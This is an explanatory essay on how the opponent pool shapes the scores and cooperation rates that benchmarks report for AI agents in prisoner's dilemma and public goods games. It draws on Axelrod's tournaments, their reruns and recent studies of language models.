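# Why cooperation benchmarks for AI agents depend on the opponent pool

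## What a cooperation benchmark is and who the opponents are

A cooperation benchmark is a test in which an AI agent plays games with other agents and is scored on how often it cooperates or how many points it earns. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran one on 25 language models and measured a cooperation rate of 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The model cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Opponents that defected more often would therefore have lowered its overall rate substantially without any change in the model.

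An opponent pool is the set of other agents, both rivals and partners, that the tested agent meets. The mix is the share of the pool that each kind of agent makes up. A cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative, averaged over the pool. Researchers have used such pools since Axelrod (1980) set computer programs from game theorists against one another in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

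### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Axelrod's programs played the prisoner's dilemma, which is still the usual game for this purpose. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their points depend on both choices:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A more in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant move. B faces the same choice, and if both players reason this way, they earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

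Other payoffs also work if they meet the two standard conditions that Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. First, the payoffs must rank, from highest to lowest, lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. Second, twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the payoffs for lone defection and lone cooperation (here 6 against 5), so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Benchmarks do not always meet the second condition. One of the four prisoner's dilemma variants in Affonso's test gives 7 points for lone defection, so two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation.

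The game was played repeatedly from the beginning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game's inventors, Flood and Dresher, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. Repetition matters because a move in one round can change what the other player does in later rounds. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. Against this opponent, always cooperating earns an expected 3/(1 − δ) points, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns more when δ is above one half, which means the game lasts more than two rounds on average. The argument weakens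 if the players know which round is the last, since nobody can punish a defection in that round.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated more with a fixed opponent than with shuffled ones. The language models in the study, from the Falcon, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi families, as a group cooperated slightly less with a fixed opponent.

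Repetition makes cooperation possible, but cooperating isn't the best reply to every opponent. Against an opponent that always defects, each cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1 and brings no benefit in later rounds, so the best reply is to defect from the first round. Against the unforgiving opponent in the last example, the best reply in a long enough game cooperates in the first round. A player must choose that first move before seeing how the opponent plays, so no strategy can be best against both. We therefore can't say which strategy is best without specifying the pool of opponents.

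### Six strategies

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* defines a strategy as a mapping from any history of the game to the next move. Six strategies recur throughout the research on cooperation, both as competitors and as fixed opponents for language models.

| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
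| Tit for tat | Cooperate | Copy the other player's last move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for the rest of the game |
| Generous tit for tat | Cooperate | As tit for tat, but answer some defections with cooperation (10% of them in Affonso's version) |
| Win-stay lose-shift, or Pavlov | Cooperate | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, switch if it earned 1 or 0 |

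The last rule amounts to cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. But it does poorly against always defect. It alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, so it averages half a point a round while the defector averages 3. Tit for tat loses only the opening round to the same opponent.

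Two copies of tit for tat can retaliate against each other for a long time after a single mistaken move, and generous tit for tat was an attempt to fix that. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* adds that tit for tat cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another copy of itself. Win-stay lose-shift can, in a sense, because if it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting.

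### Games for groups

The public goods game extends the same conflict to more than two players. In one of Affonso's versions, four players each decide how many of their 10 tokens to contribute to a common fund, and every contributed token returns half a token to each player. Contributors get back only half of each token they give, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice, even though the group receives two tokens for every one contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Affonso also used returns of 0.8 and 0.3 tokens per player. Contributing nothing is still dominant at both, but the group loses more by it at 0.8 and less at 0.3.

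Some versions add a threshold. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. If players care only about expected payoffs, the group does best by reaching the target when *p* is above one half and by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half.

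### From pairings to a summary figure

A benchmark starts with a list of agents and a rule for who meets whom. In each round of Affonso's test, each language model received a prompt with the rules, the full history of the match and a request for a choice. Randomly assigned neutral letters, such as J and F, stood for the two options so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the answer. A program read the choice from the reply, awarded the points and added the round to the history. Most games ran for ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. Averaging an agent's moves over all its matches gives its cooperation rate. Averaging its points for each pairing gives its row of the payoff table, which lists the average payoffs for every pairing of agents, including each agent with its own copy.

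Benchmarks match players in a few common ways. In self-play, all the players are copies of one agent, while in cross-play, different agents meet. An agent can also face fixed strategies such as those in the table above, with the advantage that every tested agent gets opponents that follow the same rules. Axelrod's tournaments combined all three, since each program met every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random.

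Self-play is easy to run, but it hides important differences between strategies. If nobody makes a mistake, always cooperate, tit for tat, grim trigger, generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift all cooperate with their own copies and earn 3 points in every round. Their scores are identical even though always cooperate lets an opponent exploit it forever and grim trigger never forgives a single defection. Self-play also tends to overstate cooperation. Among the 16 models that Affonso ran in both conditions, most cooperated with other models no more than they did with their own copies.

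It is sometimes possible to calculate how much the pool contributes to a published figure. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with cooperation in all of its cooperation games, and its opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds it then had to respond to. Together with the response rates of 92.8% and 4.5%, those numbers give almost exactly the overall 71.5%. The same response rates would have given about 54% if the opponents had cooperated in half of the rounds, and about 22% if they had cooperated in a tenth of them.

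The opponent pool also affects comparisons within a single study. Affonso tested nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, against fixed strategies alone. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, also played one another and themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in this larger group, and its opponents cooperated in only about half of the rounds. Its published cooperation rate is 39.8%, about 32 points below that of Opus 4.6. Judging by how it responded to opponents' moves, it would have scored a little above 50% against the opponents Opus 4.6 faced. This estimate is rough because opponents such as tit for tat cooperate more with a player who cooperates, so the models themselves caused part of the difference between the pools. For some other models, the pool hardly matters. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model with a cooperation rate of 1.5%, cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after an opponent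 had cooperated, so it would have looked uncooperative against any pool.

### Disposition, individual success and welfare

An agent's disposition to cooperate, its success among other agents, and the welfare of a population of such agents are different things, though readers tend to take a single benchmark figure as evidence of all three. Even the simplest strategies can do very well on one and very badly on another. "Always cooperate" cooperates every round in any pool, but it earns nothing in a population of defectors and 3 points a round in a population of its own copies. "Always defect" never cooperates, yet it earns 5 points a round against unconditional cooperators and only 1 in a population of its own copies.

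An agent's disposition includes what it would do in other circumstances, so its cooperation rate in one setting is weak evidence of that disposition. Huynh and colleagues showed this by having five models play with their own copies at zero risk of catastrophe, where a contribution costs the player and helps nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B contributed about the usual equal share, between 18 and 21 of their 40 units, and Grok 4.20 contributed 37. This pattern mostly held under neutral wording, which omitted the base prompt's statement that the group "must" reach the target. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropped to almost nothing. These contributions look more like a habit of paying one's share than concern for the group, and at a higher risk level the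 same habit would have looked like cooperation.

An individual player's success depends even more directly on the other players. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that performance in games like these can only be measured relative to a population. It also depends on what counts as success. Tit for tat collected the most points in Axelrod's first tournament, but Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) observe in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that it can never outscore the player it is facing, and that a ranking by matches won puts it last. In the threshold game, ranking players by earnings within their group is misleading because it rewards whoever contributed least. All six players face the same fund and the same risk, so a player who contributed less has a higher expected payoff whether or not the group reached its target, unless the group failed and catastrophe is certain.

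Welfare is the total payoff of all players, usually scaled between its lowest and highest possible values. Games with the same cooperation rate can produce different welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if both players cooperate in half of the rounds and both defect in the other half, they earn a combined average of 4 points a round. If exactly one player cooperates in each round, they earn a combined 5. The cooperation rate is 50% in both cases, but scaled welfare is 50% in the first and 75% in the second. If the same player always cooperates in the second case, that player gets nothing.

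In the threshold game, the gap between cooperation and welfare was much wider. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every self-play game, so a benchmark that counted successes would have ranked them equal. Huynh and colleagues calculated that the best possible outcome, averaged over the risk levels, was 25.5 units per player. Gemini players ended with an expected 20 units each, while Grok players ended with 5 because they kept contributing after the fund had reached the target.

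## How the same agent gets different scores from different opponents

A benchmark score is a weighted average, and the opponent pool supplies the weights. Let x(j) be the share of the pool that plays strategy j, u(i, j) the average payoff of agent i in a match against j, and c(i, j) the share of i's moves in that match that are cooperative. Then, summing over all the strategies j in the pool:

score of i = Σ x(j) · u(i, j)

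cooperation rate of i = Σ x(j) · c(i, j)

The shares add up to 1, and the second formula assumes that all matches have the same number of rounds.

### Three strategies, two pools

Take a pool of tit for tat, always defect and always cooperate, with ten-round matches, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no mistakes. Two tit for tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each, as does tit for tat with an unconditional cooperator. Against always defect, tit for tat loses the first round by 0 to 5, and then both players earn 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds. The payoff table gives the row player's points:

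| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If each strategy makes up a third of the pool, always defect leads with (14 + 10 + 50)/3 = 24.7 points. Tit for tat scores 23 and always cooperate scores 20. If tit for tat instead makes up 60% of the pool and the other two make up 20% each, tit for tat leads with 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 25.8 points. Always cooperate scores 24, and always defect falls from first place to last with 20.4.

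To find where the lead changes hands, call the shares of tit for tat, always defect and always cooperate t, d and c. Tit for tat beats always defect when

30t + 9d + 30c > 14t + 10d + 50c, which simplifies to 16t > d + 20c.

Compared with always defect, tit for tat gains 16 points when the opponent plays tit for tat, loses 1 when the opponent is a defector and loses 20 when the opponent cooperates unconditionally. Unconditional cooperators therefore help always defect far more than other defectors hurt tit for tat. In a pool without any of them, tit for tat leads as soon as it makes up more than one seventeenth of the pool. If they make up a fifth, it needs more than 28%. If they make up more than four ninths, tit for tat can't lead whatever the rest of the pool looks like. A benchmark designer who adds gentle opponents to make a pool friendlier may end up rewarding the agent that exploits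 them. (These thresholds hold for ten rounds and shift with the length of the match.)

Scores also depend on whether agents play their own copies, as they do in the calculation so far. With one entrant of each kind and no self-play, always defect scores (14 + 50)/2 = 32, tit for tat 19.5 and always cooperate 15. Always defect's lead over tit for tat grows from 1.7 points to 12.5, mainly because always defect no longer plays a defector. Axelrod's tournaments included matches between copies, while the standard tournaments in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) left them out. The choice makes less difference in a large pool, where an agent's own copy is one of many opponents.

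### When the mix can change a ranking

Changing the mix of opponents can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each does better than the other against some opponent. In the example, tit for tat never falls behind always cooperate, because its payoff is at least as high against every opponent in the table. Its lead is 9d points, so the two tie only when the pool contains no defectors.

In payoff tables from language models, the opponent pool can change the ranking of some pairs of strategies but not others. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompt styles, and the strategies played one another in matches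 of 1,000 rounds. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, the cooperative strategies earned more than the aggressive ones against each of the three kinds of opponent, so no mix of those opponents could have put the aggressive strategies ahead.

In the other three combinations, all from the Gemini models, the aggressive strategies earned more than the cooperative ones against aggressive opponents. The difference was largest for one Gemini 3.1 Pro case and for Gemini 2.5 Flash under a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. In the Flash case, the aggressive strategies averaged 1.29 points a round against aggressive opponents and the cooperative ones averaged 0.99. Against cooperative opponents, the averages were 1.80 and 2.57. The aggressive strategies lead overall when aggressive opponents make up more than about 68% of the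 pool and the rest is split evenly between cooperative and neutral opponents.

A plain average over all pairings also assumes a mix of opponents, one in which every model has an equal share. Tewolde and colleagues point this out about their own mean scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In one public goods game where the models could agree on payments to each other, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score in the equal mix but the second-worst after the mix had shifted towards the models that earned more.

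### Cooperation rates change as well

Tit for tat cooperates in all ten rounds against a copy of itself or against always cooperate, but in only one round of ten against always defect. If a share d of the pool always defects and the rest play either of the other two strategies, tit for tat's cooperation rate is 1 − 0.9d, which is 91% when a tenth of the pool always defects and 19% when nine tenths do. A reader who saw only these two figures would probably think they came from two very different agents.

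Changing the opponent pool can even reverse which of two agents is more cooperative. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) includes EasyGo among the 195 strategies in its tournaments. EasyGo defects until its opponent defects, then cooperates until the end. Over ten rounds, it never cooperates with an unconditional cooperator but cooperates nine times with an unconditional defector. In a pool of only these two kinds of opponent, if 10% are defectors, tit for tat cooperates in 91% of its moves and EasyGo in 9%. If 90% are defectors, tit for tat cooperates in 19% of its moves and EasyGo in 81%.

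Zúñiga Bolívar's study reports pairwise rates that can be used in the formula. Under the default prompt, the neutral strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 28.7% of moves against aggressive opponents, 99.3% against cooperative ones and 100% against neutral ones. If the pool has equal shares of the three kinds of opponent, the overall cooperation rate is 76%. If two thirds of the pool is aggressive and the other two kinds make up a sixth each, the rate is 52%. The same change in the pool lowers the rate from 62% to 32% for GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies, but only from 88% to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Because the size of the change depends on the agent, no standard correction can convert a rate from one pool into a rate for another.

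### Publishing the rule instead of the rate

Developers could publish the agent's rule and let readers work out its behaviour in whatever pool they care about. One reason to do this, given in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), is that a cooperation rate measured under a single payoff table may reflect a stable property of the model, the payoffs and wording used, or a different underlying rule.

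Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tried to obtain such rules directly. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The result was five probabilities per model. All the models cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, but their other answers differed:

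- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after its opponent had exploited it, meaning that it had cooperated and the opponent had defected.
- GPT-4o defected after everything except mutual cooperation, which amounts to grim trigger.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro played a variant of win-stay lose-shift that cooperated in 41 of 50 opening moves and in 21 of 50 cases after mutual defection.
- GPT-5 was close to win-stay lose-shift too, except that it cooperated in about half of the cases after exploiting its opponent.
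- Llama 3.3 70B played a version of generous tit for tat, cooperating in 13 of 50 cases after its opponent had exploited it and in 28 of 50 after mutual defection.

Models with different rules of this kind can have the same cooperation rate. When the same five models were told that the game would last at least ten rounds, and played one another and their own copies, they all cooperated in every round of all 15 pairings. Yet the probabilities imply that in ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, GPT-4o would cooperate in 10% of its moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 33%, Llama 3.3 70B in about 47% and Claude Sonnet 4, which would alternate between cooperating and defecting, in 50%.

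Still, five probabilities describe far less than a complete strategy. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a full rule for a ten-round game has to cover 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 possible histories. Pal and colleagues also ran a version that showed the models the last two rounds, which makes 21 situations, and the additional round changed some answers. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation when given only the last round, but when given two, it defected if its opponent had exploited it in the round before the mutual cooperation.

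The rules also depended on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added an instruction to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models switched to defecting always or nearly always. The phrase "Maximize your own number of points" had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B switched from its generous rule to grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round. A published rule is therefore much more useful for predicting play under the same prompt than under a different one.

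### A pool reveals only part of a rule

Most benchmarks don't require an agent to state its rule, so anyone who wants to know the rule must infer it from recorded play. The record includes only the histories that the agent and its opponents produced. If no opponent in the pool ever defects first, tit for tat, grim trigger and always cooperate leave identical records, because nobody defects at all. The same happens when each of these strategies plays against itself.

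More detailed statistics don't solve the problem. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines forgivingness as the fraction of opponents' defections that a player answers with cooperation. That fraction is undefined in the pool just described, because the opponents never defect.

Adding an always-defect opponent to the pool separates always-cooperate from tit for tat and grim trigger, but those two still look the same, since both cooperate once and then defect nine times. To tell them apart, the pool needs an opponent that defects and then cooperates again. If the opponent defects only in the first round, tit for tat cooperates in nine of ten rounds and grim trigger in one.

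Rapoport and colleagues reprint the payoff table from Axelrod's first tournament and count eight of the programs as "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect. In matches among themselves, these eight all scored between 594 and 602 points over 200 rounds, where steady cooperation would have earned 600. Against one other program, Downing, their scores ranged from 158 to 601. Without opponents like Downing, the eight would have had nearly identical scores.

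Friendly opponents can also make an agent look less cooperative than it is. *The parametrized probabilistic finite-state transducer probe game player fingerprint model* (2014) describes strategies that cooperate only after the opponent gives a kind of password, one or two defections. Unconditional cooperators never give the password, so in a pool of them such a strategy would look much like one that always defects.

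Some parts of an agent's rule never show against any opponent, because the agent's own moves prevent the situations in which they would apply. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) counts 32 deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round. Four of these defect in every round. They differ only in what they would do after a round in which they had cooperated, and without mistakes no such round occurs. An observer could find the difference only by asking the agent or by forcing it to cooperate.

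Many researchers now improve on reporting only an agent's overall cooperation rate by also reporting how often it cooperates after each kind of round. In an example tournament from Glynatsi and colleagues, the strategies PSO Gambler 1_1_1 and Winner12 had almost the same overall rate, 68.4% and 68.2%, but after mutual defection the first cooperated 14% of the time and the second 46%.

But these conditional rates can depend on the pool too. Winner12's moves depend on the last two rounds, so its cooperation rate after mutual defection is an average over the possible outcomes of the round before, and the opponents affect how often each outcome occurs. The effect can be extreme for a strategy with a long memory. Grim trigger cooperates after every cooperative move by an opponent that never defects, but after none by an opponent that defected in the first round.

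Testers can expose an agent to more histories by varying its opponents systematically. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) paired three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, with opponents that moved at random, and raised the opponents' probability of cooperating step by step. The differences between the models became clearer once that probability exceeded one half, so a test with only hostile opponents would have missed much of them. Random opponents can in principle produce any sequence of moves, but an agent may have seen any of 512 sequences of opponent moves before the last move of a ten-round match, and a hundred matches can cover at most a fifth of them.

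## Axelrod's tournaments and what happens when they are rerun

The best-known ranking of strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma comes from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Tit for tat won both, and many writers took this as evidence that it is a good strategy in general. Researchers have since rerun both tournaments with changed line-ups, which makes it possible to check how much tit for tat's success depended on its opponents.

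### The first tournament

Axelrod recruited most of the entrants from experts in game theory. The entrants submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504 points a match. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points, and constant mutual defection 200.

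Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. Eight programs were nice, two of them only because of that exception, and they took the top eight places. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Each nice program benefited from the presence of the other seven, because they cooperated with one another almost throughout.

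The eight nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their order depended on the remaining programs, mainly on two that Axelrod called kingmakers. One of these, by Leslie Downing, estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after it cooperated and after it defected, then chose the option with the best expected long-run payoff. It initially assumed that the other player wouldn't react to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat retaliated promptly but briefly, which was enough to switch Downing's program to cooperation, and earned 597 points from the match. Grim trigger, entered by the economist James Friedman, responded to the opening defections by defecting for the rest of the match and earned 207. Against the other kingmaker, a program by Jim Graaskamp, tit for tat also earned 597 points, while no other nice program earned more than 433.

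The payoff table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint makes it possible to recalculate the averages without the kingmakers:

| Nice program | Published average | Without Downing | Without Downing and Graaskamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504 | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 493 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 509 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 495 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 496 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 498 | 511 |
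| Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | 493 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 492 | 506 |

If Downing hadn't entered, Nydegger's program would have won. If Graaskamp hadn't entered either, tit for tat would have come last among the eight nice programs. Those eight would still have been far ahead of all the others, so the case for niceness was much stronger than the case for tit for tat.

Axelrod found three programs that would have beaten tit for tat. One was Downing's program with a more optimistic starting assumption. Another was tit for two tats, which defects only after the opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample submission, but nobody entered it.

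The code for the first tournament is lost, so rerunning it means rewriting the programs from Axelrod's printed descriptions. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on the mathematician Vincent Knight's blog Un peu de math, describes a rerun with 500 repetitions. Grofman's program won and tit for tat came eighth, but the top eight were the same eight nice programs as in 1980, and their scores were close together. A small mistake in rewriting a kingmaker could have changed their order, and the post gives Graaskamp's program as an example of one with an imprecise description. The rule used for Grofman's program also differs from the one in Axelrod's appendix. The rerun therefore doesn't show that Axelrod reported the wrong winner, but it is further evidence that the order of the top eight was fragile.

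### The second tournament and Axelrod's advice

In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported a second tournament with 62 entrants, all of whom could study the results of the first. They came from six countries and ranged from professors to a ten-year-old computer hobbyist. A program that moved at random brought the field to 63. To stop programs from exploiting a known last round, the rules gave every round a 0.346% chance of being the last. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pairing. The rules allowed people to submit someone else's program, but only Rapoport entered tit for tat, and it won again.

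Tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament, came 24th in the second. One of its new opponents was Tester, a program by David Gladstein that defected in the first round to test whether the other player would retaliate. If the other player did, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon began to defect in every other round. Tester never defected twice in a row against tit for two tats, which therefore kept cooperating and averaged about 1.5 points a round in this phase, while Tester averaged 4. Tester did badly against most other programs and finished 46th, but it lowered the scores of the most forgiving ones.

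Axelrod turned the results into advice, which Glynatsi and colleagues list as four suggestions:

- Don't be envious, meaning don't try to outscore the other player.
- Don't be the first to defect.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.
- Don't be too clever.

Axelrod's second suggestion, to be "nice" by never defecting first, had the clearest support. In the second tournament, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice and 14 of the bottom 15 weren't. But 39 of the 62 entries were nice, so a program that defected first gave up good scores against most of the field. The same advice could fail in a pool with fewer nice programs.

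### Rerunning the second tournament

The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives, but the final program that ran the matches is lost. Knight and colleagues got the code to compile again and connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, without rewriting the decision rules. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists the entries by code name, where tit for tat is k92r and a program by Otto Borufsen is k42r.

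Some of the programs use random numbers, and nobody knows which ones Axelrod's computer generated, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, k42r won 31%, and seven other entries shared the rest. With different random numbers, there was therefore more than a one in three chance that another program would have won. On average, tit for tat scored 2.878 points a round and k42r scored 2.861, a difference of less than three points over a match of average length.

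In its normal state, k42r plays much like tit for tat, but it can get out of mutual retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent looks random or very hostile, and if so it starts defecting. Someone following Axelrod's advice against cleverness would have had a reason to reject this strategy.

Most of the 1980 ranking held up. Although 40 of the 63 programs changed places, they usually moved by no more than three. The big exception among the leaders was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to 12th. It cooperates for ten rounds and plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that, it forgives every defection by an opponent that has cooperated at least 60% of the time, and some defections by less cooperative opponents. Knight and colleagues found that the code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of a match, so a count left over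 from an earlier match would make the next opponent look more cooperative than it was. They corrected this bug for their runs, but it is unclear whether it affected the original tournament, since it would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately. The program could also have fallen because Axelrod used a slightly different version of it or because older compilers treated the code differently. Luck alone seems an unlikely explanation, because Champion's program almost never beat the new second- and third-placed programs in the 25,000 runs.

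The pool in the rerun was also cooperative, with a mean cooperation rate of 75%. Only programs in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues suggest that many entrants knew about tit for tat's first win and designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate with programs like it. If so, the second win wasn't independent of the first, because the first had helped shape the pool.

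Tit for tat cooperated in 92% of its moves. Its reported rate was only 73% in Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament, where several of the 19 strategies were designed to exploit their opponents.

### Five opponents that predict the ranking

Axelrod found that a program's results against just five opponents were enough to predict its overall score in the second tournament almost exactly. These "representative" opponents were k60r, k91r, Ruler, Tester and Tranquilizer. If a to e are a program's average points per round against each of them, in that order, Axelrod's formula is:

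predicted score = 0.795 + 0.202a + 0.198b + 0.110c + 0.072d + 0.086e

The formula accounted for 97.9% of the variance in scores. When Knight and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own runs, the same five opponents accounted for 95.7%. They also tried larger and smaller sets and found that using more than five opponents added little.

The weights are much larger than these opponents' shares of the pool. An extra point a round against k60r, one of 63 opponents, directly raises a program's average by only 1/63, or about 0.016, but it raises the formula's prediction by 0.202, because programs that did well against k60r also tended to do well against many other opponents. An opponent's influence on the ranking also had little to do with its own success. For example, Tranquilizer, which builds up a record of cooperation before trying an occasional defection, came 27th.

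This result suggests that a small pool can rank agents about as well as a large one if its members differ enough. But Axelrod needed the results of the full tournament to pick the five, and the rerun used the same 63 programs. Neither analysis shows whether these five would predict scores against other kinds of opponents.

### Adding new entrants

Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more submissions. The library had 209 strategies that weren't in the original field. They first played all 272 strategies against one another, then used the scores to work out the result for every possible set of one to four newcomers, which comes to about 78.8 million tournaments:

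| Newcomers | Tournaments | Tit for tat wins | k42r wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Tit for tat is clearly hard to displace while most of the field is original. The newcomers themselves almost never win, although they include strategies that do far better than tit for tat in other pools. (The recovery at four newcomers is odd. Each newcomer simply adds its own matches to everyone's total, so a steadier trend would be easier to understand, and Knight and colleagues don't explain it.)

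Even four newcomers make up only 6% of a field of 67, so these tournaments test small changes to one pool. In a blog post about the work, Knight and colleagues take the result as a sign that the pool suited tit for tat unusually well, and call generalising from the tournament "a mistake". That is a fair warning about other pools, but no single addition to Axelrod's field would have won.

Larger additions do change the winner. When Knight and colleagues added all of Stewart and Plotkin's strategies at once, ZD-GTFT-2 won with 2.834 points a round. Like tit for tat, it always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, but it is more forgiving and sometimes cooperates after its opponent defects. k42r came second, generous tit for tat third, and tit for tat fourth with 2.812. The pool was still mostly cooperative, with a mean cooperation rate of about 73%, and tit for tat scored only 0.022 points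 a round less than the winner.

In the tournament with all 272 strategies, fewer than a quarter of the entries were original, and the mean cooperation rate fell to 63%. Eleven of the top 15 places went to strategies that computers had trained by trial and error. These cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. The best original entry, k42r, came 16th, so tit for tat finished lower. The trained strategies had an advantage because their training opponents came from the same library as their tournament opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* had earlier compared 176 strategies, and tit for tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions.

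### Tournaments with random line-ups

Glynatsi and colleagues drew thousands of opponent pools at random instead of choosing a particular one. For each trial, they picked between 3 and 195 strategies from the library and a match length of up to 200 rounds. They then ran four versions of the tournament with those strategies: standard, with noise, with matches that could end after any round, and with both changes. This produced about 45,700 tournaments. To compare results from tournaments of different sizes, they converted each rank to a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last and took each strategy's median.

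No strategy did well in every type of tournament. Trained strategies took ten of the top 15 places in the standard version, where the best had a median of 0.007. Glynatsi and Knight reported a median of 0.34 for tit for tat in an earlier version of the study, which would be about 22nd place in a field of 63, a respectable result over many pools but far from the top.

The study supports parts of Axelrod's advice and contradicts others. In standard tournaments, strategies that usually cooperated after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, and those that often cooperated after mutual defection tended to rank lower. This fits his advice to be nice and to reciprocate, though niceness helped less in short or noisy matches. The results gave less support to his advice against envy and cleverness. Many of the best strategies were complicated, and the winners often showed some tendency to extort,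 which means steering the game to gain more than their opponents. Strategies that tried to extort every opponent did poorly, probably because they couldn't return to cooperation with strong ones.

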